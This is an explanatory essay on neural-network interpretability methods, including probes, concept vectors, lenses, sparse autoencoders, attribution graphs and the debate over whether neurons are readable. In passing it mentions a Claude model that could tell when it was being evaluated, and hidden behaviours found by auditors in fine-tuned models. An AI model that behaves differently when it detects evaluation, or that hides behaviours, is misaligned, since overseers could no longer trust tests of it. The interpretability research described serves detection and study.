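Random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as individual neurons, so a pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is poor evidence that training gave the neuron that role. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbouring sentences found along a direction change with the dataset.

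Some patterns do carry over from one dataset to another, and the researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely with varied text and with neurons that promote one particular next word, but accepts that it could still occur. In the hospital, a neuron that seems to detect women in maternity notes might respond to something else in cardiology notes.

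### Probes and what they can learn on their own

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and looks for it in all of a layer's activations at once. The hospital would run its model on X-rays of patients whose sex it knows, record the activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict sex from them while keeping the model's weights fixed. It would then test the probe on X-rays from other patients. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off.

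A probe's high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes that use activations from the language model ELMo to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These types are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's type. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

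| Probe | Real word types | Random word types | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes look equally good when judged only on the real task. But the largest one can memorise an arbitrary type for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

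*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that success on random types must come from the probe. A word's random type depends only on the word's identity, which is usually easy to read from the activations, so even a modest probe may do well. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure.

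The hospital could run a control task by giving each patient a random label and checking whether the probe recovers it from a second X-ray of the same person. If it does, the probe can recognise individuals. Testing only on new patients would stop the probe from using that ability to predict their sex. But the network's early layers still hold nearly everything in the X-ray, so a large enough probe could learn to recognise sex from them much as it could from the X-ray itself. Its accuracy would then show only that X-rays reveal sex, which radiologists already know.

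Even a simple, selective probe can find information that the network never uses. Imagine that one activation is 1 for women and 0 for men, but every connection leading out of it has a weight of zero. A probe could predict sex perfectly from this activation, but changing its value would not affect the model's output. Training can leave such information in place because removing it would not improve the model's performance.

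### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which also measures whether the output responds to a concept. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher would:

1. collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs;
2. record the activations that both sets produce in one layer;
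3. train a linear classifier to separate them, and take the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, as the concept vector $v$;
4. calculate, for each of many zebra photographs, whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the output for "zebra".

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of photographs with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of photographs}}$$

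Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network. The researcher then repeats the process with vectors made from random photographs, to check that meaningless vectors rarely get the same score as the vector for stripes.

*Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) explains that a score near 0 means that moving towards the concept lowers the output for nearly all inputs, not that the concept is irrelevant. The score also ignores the size of each effect. Suppose a small step towards "female" lowers the hospital model's risk estimate by 5 points for ten patients and raises it by 0.01 points for ninety. The score is 0.9, which suggests that being female raises the estimate, although the average effect is a fall of about half a point. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that counting only the direction of each effect can also make scores vary widely. For example,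 when many effects are close to zero, each could turn out positive or negative.

More basically, the vector may not stand for the intended concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that concept vectors can have different effects in different layers, depend on where something appears in the picture, and be entangled with other concepts. The vectors also depend on how they are calculated. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes one alternative to training a classifier, which is to subtract the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples.

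Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much we can conclude from a vector's accuracy. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected photographs without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe with those photographs labelled as containing horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, even though their training data included no real examples of the concept. Ordinary probes were right 81% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

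The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions. Their average similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity arises because the first probe was used to choose the second one's examples. Even so, a probe can apparently get most of its accuracy from things that often appear with a concept, such as fields and fences. A vector for "female" might largely reflect body size or the clinic where the X-ray was taken.

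#### Letting the network suggest the concepts

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) note in *FACE* that concept sets assembled by hand introduce human bias. Their method is one of a family that extracts patterns from the activations automatically. It puts the activations for many images into a table $A$, one row per image, and approximates it as $UW^{\top}$, where $W$ holds a small number of patterns and $U$ records how much of each pattern every image contains. No entry can be negative, so the patterns can only add up, like parts of an object.

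A close approximation of the activations can still change the network's answer, because the network may be very sensitive to the small part left out. For photographs of trains that the network had classified perfectly, an earlier method called CRAFT produced approximations from which the network got only 40% right. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changed predictions:

$$\min_{U,W\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|A-UW^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{\top})\bigr)$$

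The second term measures how much the network's predictions change when it uses the approximation. With this penalty, the network kept all its correct answers in the same comparison. The choice of method also changed the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important pattern was the head, which most people would expect, while FACE's was the fur on the body.

FACE's patterns preserve more of the information the network needs for its answer. But the method is partly optimised to match the network's predictions, and a false explanation can match them too, as the "memorised list" explanation of the symmetry network did. A person still has to look at the pictures and decide what each pattern means, such as "fur".

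### Lenses that turn activations into words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text it holds a long list of activations, $h$, and each layer adds something to that list. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next:

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(h)$$

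A lens applies this final step to activations from an earlier layer $\ell$ to show which words they would make most likely. The main lenses differ in how they prepare the activations.

| Lens | What goes into the final step | Where the adjustment comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_\ell$ | No adjustment |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$ | Training to match the model's final output |
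| J-lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | The average effect of these activations on later ones |

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, works reasonably well on the language model GPT-2. But a model may encode information differently in early and late layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that in more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT, the lens often just returned the word the model had read. In GPT-Neo, it consistently favoured certain words, so its average word probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average word probabilities of two complete models differed by only 0.0068 bits, though one model was 75 times as large as the other.

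Their tuned lens corrects this by training a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ for each layer to bring its predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. It is much less biased, and when Belrose and colleagues removed the directions it relied on most, the model's output tended to change a lot too. But the lens is trained to predict the final answer even when the activations hold an intermediate step.

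Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers computed how small changes to the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ affect the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$, and averaged over positions and 1,000 samples of text:

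$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Because of the averaging, the J-lens shows words that the activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later, even if the model never says them in this case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On questions with such hidden steps, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

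A word can appear in a J-lens reading even when the model's task doesn't depend on it. In one experiment, the model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same replacement.

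In the other case, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own line in roughly the right place. It must have kept track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked the model for the count. A concept can therefore affect the output without showing up in the lens.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. If "female" appears while the hospital's model reads a note, it could refer to the patient, the doctor or the patient's sister. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the readings mix words the model is about to produce with concepts that matter at scattered points in the text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours slowly changing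 patterns closely tied to the output, so it is more likely to miss brief ones.

### Four answers about one patient's sex

The hospital could therefore get results like these, all from the same model:

| Tool | Result | Tempting conclusion | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | No neuron's picture looks male or female | The model doesn't represent sex | Nobody recognised sex in these pictures |
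| Linear probe | Predicts sex correctly for 95% of new patients | The model uses sex | The activations contain sex, or something that goes with it |
| Concept vector | Score of 0.5 for heart disease, no different from random vectors | Sex has no effect on the risk estimate | A step along this vector has no consistent effect in one direction |
| J-lens | "Female" appears only when someone asks about pregnancy | The model works out sex only when asked | The model can put sex into words when the question needs it |

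These results are compatible. Information about sex may be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron's picture shows it but a probe can detect it by combining their activity. The concept vector's score could be 0.5 because sex raises the risk estimate for older patients and lowers it for younger ones. The J-lens might show nothing during the risk estimate for the same reason that it showed no line lengths. To find out whether sex affects the estimate, the hospital would have to change the model's internal information about sex and see whether the estimate changes, while making sure that it had not also changed the information about body size.

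### The limits of a person's list of concepts

All these tools depend on concepts that people already have. Probes and concept vectors can test only for concepts that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Lenses are limited to the model's vocabulary, and someone has to recognise what a generated image or an automatically extracted pattern shows. A hospital that tested only for sex, age and smoking would miss a pattern that none of its staff had imagined. ARC's researchers found that one *AlgZoo* neuron corresponded roughly to the largest number before the latest one, a concept that few people would have listed in advance.

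A list can also make a network seem more familiar than it is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers closely examine patterns they discover without labels, because they have to work out what the patterns mean, but rarely question a vector they trained to find a named concept. Suppose the hospital's model has learned a quantity that combines the width of the chest with the density of breast tissue. It would separate most women from most men, so a probe for sex would find it and the staff would call it "sex". They might discover the difference only when a woman had had a mastectomy and the model treated her as a man.

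## Breaking the network into readable parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the algorithm inside a network. Its researchers start from the network itself rather than from a list of human concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

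Much of the disagreement concerns the first step, because a network does not come with its parts marked. Neurons are the obvious candidates. In a transformer, each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the running list of activations at its position, multiplies its own fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the list. If every neuron computed something people could name, people could read the network one neuron at a time.

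### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

For years, most researchers thought neurons were bad parts to break a network into. In a famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image network from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Neurons in language models looked worse. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, recalls two attempts to grade them in 2023. In Anthropic's, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the grader could not form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

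The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand fully. Some of them fitted five concepts into two activations by spacing the directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To read concept $i$ back out, such a network measures how far the activations $h$ point along that concept's direction $d_i$, subtracts a threshold, and treats anything below zero as zero:

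$$r_i=\max(0,\;h\cdot d_i-0.31)$$

The threshold is just large enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours, which is $\cos 72^\circ\approx 0.309$.

| Concepts present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are correct. In the third, the network misses both concepts that are present and detects one that is absent, because directions 2 and 5 add up to a short arrow pointing along direction 1. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if such pairs rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first of the two activations is positive for concepts 1, 2 and 5 and negative for 3 and 4, and nothing about the concepts explains that grouping.

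A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two concepts, "cat" along $(1,1)$ and "car" along $(1,-1)$. The first neuron responds to both concepts, but their directions are perpendicular, so they never interfere, and rotating the axes is enough to give each concept its own axis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers evidence that a similar change of axes helps in AlexNet, an early image network. The paper compares neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and finds that the components give more complete and easier-to-understand explanations.

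### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are in superposition, rotating the axes won't separate them, because there are more concepts than axes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find the overlapping directions. Its encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one entry per learned feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

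$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e)\qquad\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one learned feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\text{loss}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of learned features, so only a few are active for any input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

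The two terms pull against each other, and this costs information. Suppose the hospital's model reads "no chest pain" in a doctor's note, and three of its activations are $(3, 4, 0.5)$. The first two together represent chest pain, along the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the third represents the "no". An autoencoder with one learned feature for each, and $\lambda=1$, could describe the activations in these two ways:

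| | "Chest pain" | "No" | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 0.5 | (3, 4, 0.5) | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| What training prefers | 4.5 | 0 | (2.7, 3.6, 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Training favors the second description because it has the lower loss. Its squared error is only 2% of the squared length of the original, but even an error this small can change what the next layer does. Suppose that layer raises an alarm when the first activation minus ten times the third is above zero. The real activations give $3-5=-2$, so there is no alarm. The reconstruction keeps the chest pain but loses the "no", giving $2.7-0=2.7$, so the model raises an alarm about a pain the patient does not have.

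Newer designs limit the number of active learned features instead of penalising their total strength. This stops "chest pain" from shrinking to 4.5, but it can still leave out a small remainder.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made it predict the next word only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thinks many people miss this because of how papers report loss, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but both are increases of 0.5. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true but guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

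The names of learned features can also mislead. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour when the researchers turned it down. One group, for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that all seemed to represent blue, but closer examination showed that one of them was not specific to blue. Autoencoders can also produce features that look readable from networks with random weights.

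Anthropic still uses autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly, then checking which learned features were active. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over each speaker's turn and train the autoencoder on the averages.

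In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's most active learned features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged one's top feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses details. A judge model picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time using the ordinary features and 74% of the time using the averaged ones. It still preferred the averaged features as a full description 77% of the time.

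### Attribution graphs

A list of active learned features does not show how they lead to an answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains how to trace the steps for a single prompt.

First, they build a replacement model. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it is given, but a related device called a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. In Anthropic's version, a learned feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the output of later layers, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. On its own, this replacement predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time.

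For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the replacement missed:

$$y_\ell=\sum_i f_i\,d_{i\to\ell}+e_\ell$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the real output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, each $f_i\,d_{i\to\ell}$ is what one learned feature contributes to it, and $e_\ell$ is the error term. The corrected replacement also uses the original model's attention patterns. Its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

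The graph has a node for each active learned feature, each input word, each likely output and each error term. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the strengths of the arrows into a learned feature add up to the total that activates it, apart from a constant. Error nodes have arrows out but none in, because the graph doesn't explain what produces them. A full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune the nodes that contribute little to the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar learned features by hand and name each group.

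*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated a group for Texas, which combined with a group for saying a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas group with one for California inside the original model, the output changed to "Sacramento". This test is much stronger evidence for the graph than its tidiness is, because it used the original model and could have failed. Another graph shows that the model adds numbers by a different method from the one in its written explanation.

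The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. They write that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, a graph can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. For long or complicated prompts, the error terms and the number of nodes both grow, so the graph becomes less complete and harder to follow.

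### Why DeepMind moved on

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) tests whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The test included kinds of messages that were absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations did very well. Probes restricted to a few features the autoencoders had learned did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

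The researchers also listed faults in the autoencoders. Some concepts had no learned feature, and others had one that unexpectedly failed to activate in some cases where the concept was present. For example, a learned feature for "words starting with E" might not activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature covers that word. Someone reading the list of active learned features would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

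The team gave autoencoders lower priority but did not call them useless. Its test favours probes in one respect, because someone had already chosen harmful intent as the target and labelled examples of it. An autoencoder might be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, which the test did not measure.

By December 2025 the team had gone further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could check on today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work with a Claude model that could tell when it was being evaluated. Adding a simple direction to the model's activations had influenced this ability more effectively than complicated methods had. He also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

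### Cammarata changes his mind

DeepMind's team doubted that autoencoders were worth the effort. Cammarata, now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, doubts that they were ever needed. He worked on the evidence that persuaded much of the field, himself included, that neurons were tangled, and he now thinks that he and others misread it.

Cammarata starts with the cat-and-car neuron. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron using visualisations that stay closer to real photographs, and looked at what suppresses it as well as what excites it. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats excite it, and round things suppress it.

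The other classic case was a car detector in InceptionV1 that fed into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car concept among unrelated neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says no later neuron retrieves it. According to 高, the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and some cars do in photographs.

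He blames the messiness of InceptionV1's deep layers on its design. He trained a version of the same size on the same photographs, adding improvements that later networks adopted for other reasons, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

The original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the new visualisations don't simply make every neuron look readable in the way that a preference for natural-looking images can.

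He also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, which is when superposition should appear. He reports that he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but they had become broader, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

The result is evidence against superposition in that layer, but the layer detects curves and edges, which appear in almost every photograph. The five-concept example worked only when the wrong pairs rarely occurred together, so the superposition hypothesis predicts little packing among such common patterns. Rare patterns, such as the millions of names and facts in a language model, would be a better place to look.

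For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two ends, or poles, separately:

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

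He thinks most of what still looks like a mixture is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

This is a real alternative to superposition, because it predicts that each new use of a neuron will be close to an older one. It is also easy to abuse, because someone can connect almost any two things with enough steps. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other things that are yellow, round or found in fields. The explanation is much more convincing when someone has watched the neuron acquire its uses in that order during training, as Cammarata says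 he has done, than when someone invents the chain afterwards.

He warns that the 90% is a rough number, because it depends on what counts as one thing and how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It sometimes seemed to have unrelated functions as well, until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". A tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed this.

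When he examined some samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. But in BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so neither the 90% nor the 97% figure is evidence that neurons are special unless random directions score lower under the same rules.

### Switching off nine tenths of the neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata and are also at Goodfire, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer's neurons are divided into many groups (the experts), and a component called a router selects a few groups for each token.

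The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at once. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If only the strong activations matter much, a person can ignore the weak ones, which are the hardest to interpret.

Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies to the 2.9% figure. By the scaling formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model whose loss rises 2.9% from 2.0 performs roughly as well as one trained with a third of the computing power. That is still much better than the tenth or hundredth he estimated for autoencoders in 2024. The 2.9% is also an average, so it could come from slight damage everywhere, or from no damage on 97% of tokens and a doubled loss on the rest. If the damaged tokens had something in common, like the self-employed applicants in the loan example, the average would not show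 it.

Next, they traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped each neuron's uses by these connections. Most neurons had either a single use or one that far outweighed the others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. One responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

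- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting these predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

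The second test is the most demanding, because a description passes only if it captures something that the rest of the network uses. The first is easier than it sounds, because the description "Colorado" would separate the Colorado neuron's usual texts from random ones very well even if the neuron responded equally to Utah. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The third shows that a description has found one thing that excites the neuron, but you can infer little about a neuron's other values from its maximum, as Geirhos and colleagues proved for visualisations. Both the simulation and Cammarata's higher figure also leave out weak activations, so the researchers tested the neurons in the range where they look most readable.

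### What a neuron adds to the answer

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons do as well as autoencoders at explaining a behaviour with few parts. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also returned to the question about the capital of a city's state and found small sets of neurons for the hidden step from city to state. Using neurons avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error because neurons are already part of the model.

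*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the running list of activations, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, but its output has an obvious function in both cases, which is to help the model produce the word "John". An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

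In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

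Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, which can miss things that affect a model's output, such as line length in a text. The lens could therefore make neurons look cleaner than they are by showing only the nameable part of what they add.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. This fits DeepMind's experience with autoencoders. Neurons did better at steering, where they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given further training, and helped show how most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide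 the knowledge instead of removing it.

### A smaller share of a much larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured it in 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it calculated how many neurons the model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In every family of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

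| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect fifteen-word description, reading the descriptions for a single token would take 300 hours at 238 words a minute, the rate that Suzuki and Wang used.

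The group also questions the 92.2% figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a "shared expert", a set of neurons that processes every token, and they left it untouched. If those neurons are counted, their rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% by ranking all the neurons together.

The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each neuron responded to only a few kinds of token, partly because the router had already sent similar tokens to that neuron's expert. When the researchers sorted the tokens by similarity without the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

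These counts don't show that the neurons are hard to read, since inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested any descriptions, though it plans to do so next. The counts also cover everything the model does at a token, while a person usually wants to explain one behaviour, which may depend on far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for verbs. Some of the increase in large models may come from the 2.9% limit, which is stricter for a better model. It allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3 but only 0.058 from a loss of 2, and each hundredth is harder to recover at the lower loss.

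### Which texts, and what "readable" means

Both sides measured neurons on collections of text, and the choice of text can change what a neuron seems to do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters asks which documents Goodfire used. People want explanations mainly for surprising behaviour, so the post proposes tests on puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strings known to make models malfunction, and on attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The 95% result does not show whether this standard is met, because anyone who sees "Denver" in a passage might guess that the model has something active for Colorado.

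Other critics accept much of the data but object to the conclusion. Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news digest of an MIT Technology Review story, reports that he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. In the same digest, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

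Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they are shares of different things. Cammarata's figure refers to a model's components, while Hilton's centre aims to understand the whole model. Deciphering five of the sixteen neurons in the centre's *AlgZoo* network was not enough for that. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far and that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. The neuron studies also leave out attention, which determines what information each neuron receives.

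The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

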